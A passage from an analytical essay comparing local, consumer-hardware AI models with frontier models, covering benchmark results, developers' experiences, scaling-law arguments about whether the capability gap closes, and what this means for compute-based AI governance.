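| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | 48 GB | 48.7% |
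| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 128 GB | 71.3% |

Over the same period, accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold. The paper attributes a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better hardware. The factor of 3.1 is also the ratio of 71.3 to 23.2, so this split attributes the entire gain in accuracy to the models and only the lower power use to the hardware. But better hardware also contributed to accuracy, because GPT-OSS-120B takes about 60 GB at 4 bits and would not have fitted on either of the older cards.

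Comparing models of the same size better shows what improved methods achieved. Qwen3 8B handled 57.5 percent of the queries in 2025, about 9 points more than Llama 3.1 8B had a year earlier. The share handled by the best local model rose nearly 23 points over that year, so by this comparison, more than half of the gain came from moving to a larger model.

That was possible partly because the paper counts models with up to 20 billion *active* parameters as "local". This definition includes GPT-OSS-120B, which does not fit on a consumer graphics card, but excludes Qwen3 32B, which does. Qwen3 32B's success rate was only slightly lower, at 69.5 percent compared with 71.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B, so a model that fits on one consumer card had almost reached the headline figure by 2025.

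Phones were further behind. A 4-bit version of Qwen3 4B on an iPhone 16 Pro handled 38.0 percent of a smaller set of queries and averaged 37 seconds per query. On an M4 Max, the same model at the same precision handled 44.5 percent in 3.5 seconds. The phone has only 8 GB of memory, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute its lower accuracy to the way its software rounds the weights and to pressure on the cache.

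### What single questions leave out

The million queries contain no follow-up questions, tools or images. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also removed chat queries in languages other than English and those longer than 32,000 characters, roughly a dozen pages. The sample therefore leaves out the long documents and programming projects that many people use AI for.

A small additional experiment covered tasks in which a model acts over many turns. GAIA's tasks are for a general assistant with tools, and Terminal-Bench 2's require typing commands into a computer. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

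| Test | Model | Mac with 128 GB | Data-centre cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (165 tasks) | Qwen3 30B | 6.4 | 8.6 |
| | MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2 | 16.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (80 tasks) | GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| | MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5 | 39.7 |

The models did nearly as well on the Mac as in the data centre, even though the Mac ran compressed versions. The differences of about 2 points are within the margin of error. But the Mac took about 11 times as long.

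The scores are low. Qwen3 30B, the only one of these models that fits on a single consumer card, completed about one GAIA task in 16 on the Mac, although it did respectably on single questions. The experiment shows that a model's success on single questions is a poor guide to its success as an agent. It included no closed frontier model, so it can't measure how far local models lag behind the frontier on long tasks.

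### Reports from developers

Software developers have tried local models on longer tasks in their own work. Ellis, whose small company makes infrastructure software, wrote in June 2026 about running Qwen models on an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card. The card paid for itself within two or three months through one business use. Ellis still did not trust the model to work unsupervised, and the company used Claude or OpenAI's Codex for most of its programming.

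The published scores make the two kinds of model look closer than that. Ellis cites 77.2 percent for Qwen 3.6 27B on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, and 88.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The local model therefore fails on 22.8 percent of the problems, twice Opus's 11.4 percent. A person who has to find and repair the failures would notice that more than the difference in successes, which some people read as about 12 percent.

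Ellis also doubts that the test represents the company's work. The test's problems come from open-source Python projects, where most code does one thing at a time, while Ellis's company writes systems in Go that split work among many parts running at once. Because the test is public, developers can easily train a small model for it, and that model may not do as well on code like the company's.

*Viability of local models for coding* describes another developer's experience, which was similar in some ways. Local models, especially the smaller ones, often reasoned in circles, repeatedly starting sentences with words such as "wait" and "actually". In a few runs with reasoning switched off, the models were faster and did as well or slightly better. The article also warns that models not specifically trained to use tools often write tool calls that the surrounding software can't read. Lian and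 colleagues measured similar problems in compressed models, as did Jang and colleagues, so the complaints probably aren't due only to unusual setups.

Willison reported a more favourable result in 2026. A new paper had shown that frontier models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, could work out what a small neural network does by reading its weights as text. Willison tried one of the paper's examples with Qwen 3.8 27B running on a laptop, and it managed to interpret the weights too. One success is little evidence of reliability, but it shows that some abilities researchers had just demonstrated in frontier models were already available on a laptop.

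These accounts describe a few people's own tasks rather than controlled tests, but they are broadly compatible with the lag estimates. Ellis says many programmers began leaving all their coding to frontier models between November 2025 and January 2026. With a lag of 10 to 12 months, a local model of similar ability would arrive between September 2026 and January 2027, so Ellis's disappointment in June is consistent with the estimates.

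### A forecast for ordinary laptops

An ordinary laptop has much less memory than an RTX 6000 Pro or a top-end MacBook. In June 2026, Pateder forecast in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* when a model that runs on a typical MacBook Air would match Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models at the time. The forecast covers several capability levels and several amounts of memory, from that of a $1,000 computer to that of a $5,000 one.

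Pateder's forecast assumes that frontier models will keep improving and that the best open models trail them by about four months on benchmarks, with smaller open models further behind. It also assumes that laptops won't improve, which Pateder considers conservative. Faster progress in AI could also bring the dates forward. The dates are for matching benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance in real use to take about 6 to 12 months longer.

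If the 2029 in the title applies to laptops, the forecast implies a lag of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 years. That is much longer than the 6 to 12 months Epoch AI found for the best consumer graphics card, mainly because a MacBook Air has to use a much smaller model. The four-month assumption may also be too short, because the lag is much longer on private tests. The forecast's other assumptions could offset this, particularly if cheap laptops gain memory after all.

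Pateder doesn't think most consumers will need the strongest model. Fable 5 was a large improvement for difficult software engineering, but Pateder noticed no difference when asking about cooking or planning a dinner. For such questions, a laptop model that is years behind the frontier could be good enough. For work that keeps benefiting from more capable models, a 2029 laptop model would match the frontier of 2026, but users would still have to compare it with the frontier of 2029.

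## Whether the gap closes or persists as the frontier keeps growing

Frontier developers use most of the techniques that improve local models, so the frontier advances too. They distil their own models, train them to reason at length, and run them on chips built for low-precision arithmetic. The largest open models are mixtures of experts. Looping is the main exception, since data centres have less need to save memory. The gap could therefore persist even if every technique works as well as its inventors hope.

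Whether a shared technique narrows the gap depends on how one measures it. By Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the size penalties of a 27-billion-parameter and a trillion-parameter model differ by 0.081. If a new method doubled the effective parameter count of both models, both penalties would fall by 21 percent and the difference would shrink to 0.064, but the larger model would still have 37 times as many effective parameters.

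### Cheaper access and higher performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance over time. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had already described both effects for methods that need less training data.

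Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with a large investor, a smaller company and an individual who all want to train a model with "Capability X". The table adds invented budgets and assumes that each step makes training 100 times cheaper.

| Step | Cost of Capability X | Large investor ($100 million) | Company ($1 million) | Individual ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | no | no | no |
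| 1 | $100 million | yes | no | no |
| 2 | $1 million | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | $10,000 | yes | yes | yes |

At step 3, everyone has Capability X, but the large investor can still afford 10,000 times as much computation as the individual and so gets new capabilities first. Most evidence that small models have caught up with older large models illustrates the access effect and doesn't measure the gap at a given date.

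Pilz and colleagues identify conditions that would narrow or widen the gap. If performance has a ceiling, the leader reaches it and the others catch up, as happened with recognising handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99 percent in the early 2000s. Rising investment helps leaders pull further ahead. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Leaders also extend their lead if they keep their best methods to themselves.

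### The meek-models argument

Diminishing returns could have much the same effect as a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, work out what happens if they do. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training every year, while the frontier developer starts with the same budget and increases it exponentially. Both balance model size and training text efficiently, so their loss depends only on effective training compute C:

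L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by the gain from better methods. It grows for three reasons:

- Better hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year.
- Better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective each year, according to the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues.
- The frontier developer's investment grows 3.57-fold a year. This figure is the fivefold yearly growth in frontier training compute divided by the 1.4 that comes from hardware.

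The meek developer benefits from the first two, so its effective compute grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92-fold a year. The frontier developer's grows about 14-fold. Subtracting one loss from the other removes the fixed floor of 1.7 and leaves

gap = A × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

Here t is the number of years, A is 1070, α is 0.155 and C₀ is the initial compute. At 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, $1,000 buys 10²⁰ operations, and the formula becomes

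gap = 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

Each year, the meek developer removes 19 percent of its loss above the floor, and the frontier developer removes 34 percent. The frontier developer pulls ahead at first but soon has little left to remove.

| Years | Frontier investment relative to the meek budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 67 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
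| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.01 |

Setting the gap's rate of change to zero gives the date when it is largest:

t = 1/(α ln g_i) × ln[ln(g_h g_alg g_i) / ln(g_h g_alg)]

Here g_h, g_alg and g_i are the growth rates of hardware, algorithms and investment. With the numbers above, the gap peaks 5.07 × 0.658, or about 3.3, years after the meek budget was last enough for a frontier model. For a $1,000 budget, that was 2017, so the gap would have peaked around 2020. For a budget of $25,000 to $50,000, which is what GPT-2 cost in 2019, it would have peaked in the early to mid-2020s.

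The date of the peak depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. With the exponent of 0.057 from Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling law, the formula gives a peak at about 9 years, while the paper gives about 10. The assumption that investment grows forever matters less. By year 20, the frontier developer would be spending about $110 trillion on one model, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, so the growth has to slow at some point. But when Gundlach and colleagues stopped the growth after five years, the gap barely changed because returns were already so small.

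A small gap in loss does not necessarily mean a small gap in ability, but the paper gives two reasons why the measure is still useful. First, scores on the MMLU exam follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the difference in scores also rises and then shrinks, though it lasts longer if a task requires several correct answers in a row. Second, models with similar losses are hard to tell apart. An observer who knows the probabilities each model gave to every token can say with 95 percent confidence which model predicts better after seeing, on average, a number of tokens equal to 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. That is 13 tokens when the gap peaks and about 220 after 20 years. But 220 tokens is only about half a page, so over a long program or report, even the smallest gap in the table would leave many places where the models differ.

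### A fixed budget for running models

The training argument applies poorly to local models. Laptop owners don't train the models they run, and the companies that do may spend far more than $1,000. But the size of model a laptop can run stays roughly fixed. Longer training can't remove the size penalty, so a 27-billion-parameter model approaches the frontier only if better methods keep raising its effective parameter count.

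Gundlach and colleagues' second model comes closer to this situation. Its meek user has a fixed budget for running models, for example one cent per million tokens. They assume that the effective size of the model this budget can run grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest of several estimates of how fast prices fall. In balanced training, compute grows with the square of model size, so nine times the size corresponds to 81 times the compute. Algorithmic progress adds another factor of 2.8. The effective training compute behind the user's model therefore grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold at the frontier. A user who started a million times behind would catch up in five years and would then be running the best model in the world.

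That result depends almost entirely on the ninefold rate. In this model, the user gains on the frontier only if effective size grows more than 2.2-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they count some algorithmic progress twice, though they think the overlap is small. If the overlap were complete, the required rate would be 3.7-fold a year.

The densing law's nearly elevenfold yearly rise passes both tests easily. The improvement from Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen3 4B on MMLU is about 2.6-fold a year, which passes only the easier test. The fitted trend for recall of obscure facts, about 1.3-fold a year, fails both. On these figures, local models would catch up in reasoning but fall further behind in factual knowledge.

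Falling prices also overstate what a laptop gains. A data centre can spread the cost of reading a model's weights over many users, and competition pushes prices down, but neither gives a laptop more memory. The results from Gundlach and colleagues reflect this difference. Among commercial models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the gap to the best model on MMLU-Pro closed very quickly. When they grouped open models by parameter count instead, they called the data "inconclusive" and thought the gap looked constant or growing.

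They do not think this refutes the theory. Models with 7 billion parameters were last at the frontier around 2023, so by the training argument their gap should peak around 2027. But the gap among the similarly priced models was largest in 2023 and 2024. The theory may therefore be right about the general shape of the gap but predict its timing poorly.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson later joined two colleagues to examine how far the conclusion depends on measuring performance by loss. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider any measure P(C) that rises smoothly with effective compute, or at least never falls. They call it meek if

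P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0

as time passes, for any growth rates b > a > 1 and any initial compute. In other words, the developer with faster-growing compute ends up with no lasting advantage on that measure. If the difference does not disappear, the measure is "mighty".

Every measure with an upper limit is provably meek. Both developers' scores get ever closer to the limit, so the difference between them must vanish. The result applies to every test scored from 0 to 100 percent.

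An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof assumes that the measure's growth relative to log log C eventually either keeps rising or keeps falling. The boundary is log log C because taking the logarithm once turns exponential growth into a straight line, and the two developers' lines still move apart. Taking it again turns the ratio of the two lines into a difference that approaches a constant, which is about 0.66 when compute grows 14-fold a year for one developer and 3.92-fold for the other.

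Very few useful measures grow that slowly. Increasing compute a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations, raises log log C only from 3.83 to 4.09. The table shows how the gap changes for different kinds of measure.

| Growth with compute | Example | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at a maximum | Score on a fixed test | Disappears |
| Like log log C | The boundary case | Settles at a constant |
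| Like log C | Capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Grows by a similar amount every year |
| Like a power of C | Length of task a model can complete | Grows exponentially |

The theorems concern the long run only. A gap that eventually closes can first grow for years, and they say nothing about how many.

### The same ability on two measures

Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use the same coding agents. The first checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. Success can't exceed 100 percent, so in time this engineer will hardly notice the difference between a cheap model and the best one. The second engineer wants to hand over the longest task the agent can finish with a tolerable error rate. Task length has no upper limit, so this engineer keeps benefiting from frontier models.

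Both outcomes follow from the same error rate. Suppose an answer takes T tokens and the model gets each one right with probability e^(−L), where L is the loss above the floor. The whole answer is then right with probability e^(−LT), so when errors are rare, the error rate is about L × T. Halving the error rate therefore means halving L. Since L is proportional to compute^(−0.155), this takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 90, times as much compute.

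The first engineer considers it a poor bargain to spend 90 times as much to raise accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent. The second engineer disagrees, because halving the error rate doubles the length of task that can be delegated to the model. If each step fails with probability ε, the longest task the model can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1 percent and 138 at 0.5 percent.

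Fogelson and colleagues also apply their growth rates to measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. At the frontier, it has doubled about every seven months. In the example, a fixed-budget developer starts level with GPT-4 in March 2023 and follows the same path as the frontier at 55 percent of the speed. The following figures come from their published constants.

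| Date | Time horizon, frontier | Time horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| March 2028 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| March 2033 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

On one-hour tasks, the gap widens from 22 percentage points to 27, then narrows to 3. Over the same years, the gap in time horizon grows from under an hour to about seven working years. Fogelson and colleagues present this as a stylised example, not a forecast, and a trend that has held for a few years may not hold for ten.

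If the simple link between loss and errors held, 14-fold yearly growth in effective compute would halve the error rate, and double the time horizon, only about every 20 months. METR found that time horizons have doubled every seven months, nearly three times as fast, so something besides lower loss must be improving them.

For a local user, the framework narrows the question of catching up to whether there is a point beyond which a better answer has no extra value. Such a point probably exists for summarising an email or fixing a short function, but may not exist for designing a drug or running a software project for a month.

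### Methods that do not spread

The convergence argument assumes that every developer shares the 2.8-fold yearly gain from better algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines how much of that gain is shared. It uses MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much compute, release date and developer each contributed to a model's score.

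Progress shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024. That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, a little faster than the rate assumed in the meek-models argument. But some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, with company-specific methods contributing about as much as shared progress.

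At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The top model's training compute rose almost 5,000-fold over the period, far more than any gain in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues conclude that proprietary methods matter less for advancing the frontier than for building small, efficient models.

If the best recipes for small models stay secret, fewer companies can produce good ones, but local users need only the weights, which several companies in the study publish. The estimates are uncertain because Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside guesses for the training compute of many closed models. They also left out reasoning models. Some of the advantage that seems to come from secret methods could instead come from access to a good teacher model or from tuning for the benchmark.

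Secrecy delays convergence considerably, even if it doesn't prevent it. Suppose the meek developer in the earlier example gets only a 1.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms while the frontier developer keeps the full 2.8-fold gain. The gap then peaks a year later, at 0.37 instead of 0.20, and after ten years it is 0.25 instead of 0.09. Methods that help more at larger scale, which Davidson discusses, would have a similar effect. Fogelson and colleagues point out that meek measures still converge eventually, as long as shared progress never stops completely.

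### Training beyond human text

The loss formula describes how well a model predicts a fixed body of text, most of it written by people. Gundlach and colleagues explain convergence by arguing that this prediction requires a limited number of abilities. Larger models learn increasingly rare ones, which improve the average prediction less and less. The researchers are unsure whether the argument holds for models trained with reinforcement learning or on model-generated text, because such training changes what a model learns as well as how well it learns.

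Small models could match the frontier in loss, the measure that the meek-models argument uses, and still be far less capable. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a more favourable view of loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that most other methods harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding advances in AI. If so, convergence in loss would matter a great deal. But OpenAI's own loss has not followed the smooth curve of diminishing returns. It has started to fall much faster, a change that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham date to February 2026.

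A comment in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the acceleration is a delayed catch-up. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and unused computing power took effect within months. If so, returns may soon diminish again. gw proposes this as the default explanation without claiming certainty. Either way, a developer can stray from the trend for years, which makes any date for the largest gap doubtful.

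### When a small edge decides

In a contest, it matters little that two competitors are both excellent if one of them is reliably better. Chess programs are a clear case. Researchers can give each player a strength such that player A beats player B with probability

A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

Suppose a human champion has a strength of 1, a program on a phone has 100 and a program in a data centre has 10,000. Ignoring draws, the phone program beats the champion 99 percent of the time and the data centre program does so 99.99 percent of the time. The two programs are practically equal against human opponents, but the data centre program wins 99 percent of the games between them.

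Pilz and colleagues give trading, lawsuits and competition for people's attention as cases where a small advantage can bring a disproportionate reward. In the extreme case, the best-performing model wins the entire contract. Fogelson and colleagues note that their theorems don't cover such prizes, because the reward also depends on the rival's performance. The frontier model could keep winning even as its lead shrinks toward zero. A local model may therefore be good enough to draft a contract but not to negotiate one against an opponent with a better model.

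### What each outcome means for compute-based rules

Many proposals for governing AI target large-scale computing because data centres are easier to find and monitor than software. Gundlach and colleagues cite thresholds of 10²⁵ training operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in the United States, as well as American export controls on chips. Such rules assume that dangerous abilities require a lot of compute.

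If an ability is dangerous as soon as a model has it, the access effect eventually makes a fixed compute limit ineffective. Helping a novice through the key steps of making a weapon may be such an ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, with the upper figure coming from MIRI. It warns that governments would have to keep lowering their compute thresholds, and that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

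An RTX 4090 running at full speed for a year performs about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, a 40,000th of 10²⁶. By a rough calculation, it would take nearly ten years of threefold yearly efficiency gains, or less than three years of 60-fold gains, before one year on the card was enough to train the equivalent of a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations. The faster estimate includes the benefit of copying from existing models, and neither rate necessarily holds for such a small training run.

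Local models weaken these rules sooner than that, because users download models instead of training them. Alibaba trained Qwen3 4B with less than a tenth of the compute set by the European threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that distillation can keep a capable model below a threshold, and that extra inference compute can make a model riskier without more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that monitoring inference instead would have the same problem, since running a model with a given ability also takes less and less compute. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulated campaigns of social harm and found that many would be easy to carry out on consumer hardware.

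After Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, backslashN called this really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters might already be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir_Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take, and guessed that a model like Claude Fable 5 would need about 10²⁶ operations even with this year's better methods.

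Controlling large-scale compute remains useful if the abilities that matter have no ceiling or depend on outperforming competitors. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls could then preserve a lasting advantage, whereas for abilities with a ceiling they only delay others from catching up. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to discover most dangerous abilities first, so overseeing them would give some warning before those abilities spread. Developers could use that time to build defences with their stronger models, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology.

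Another option is to limit something other than compute. Pachocki has proposed shared limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that limiting pre-training would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. A loss limit would also miss a small model like VibeThinker, whose abilities come largely from post-training. Gundlach and colleagues suggest regulating data, algorithms and research breakthroughs instead, but these are easier to copy than a data centre and much harder to count.
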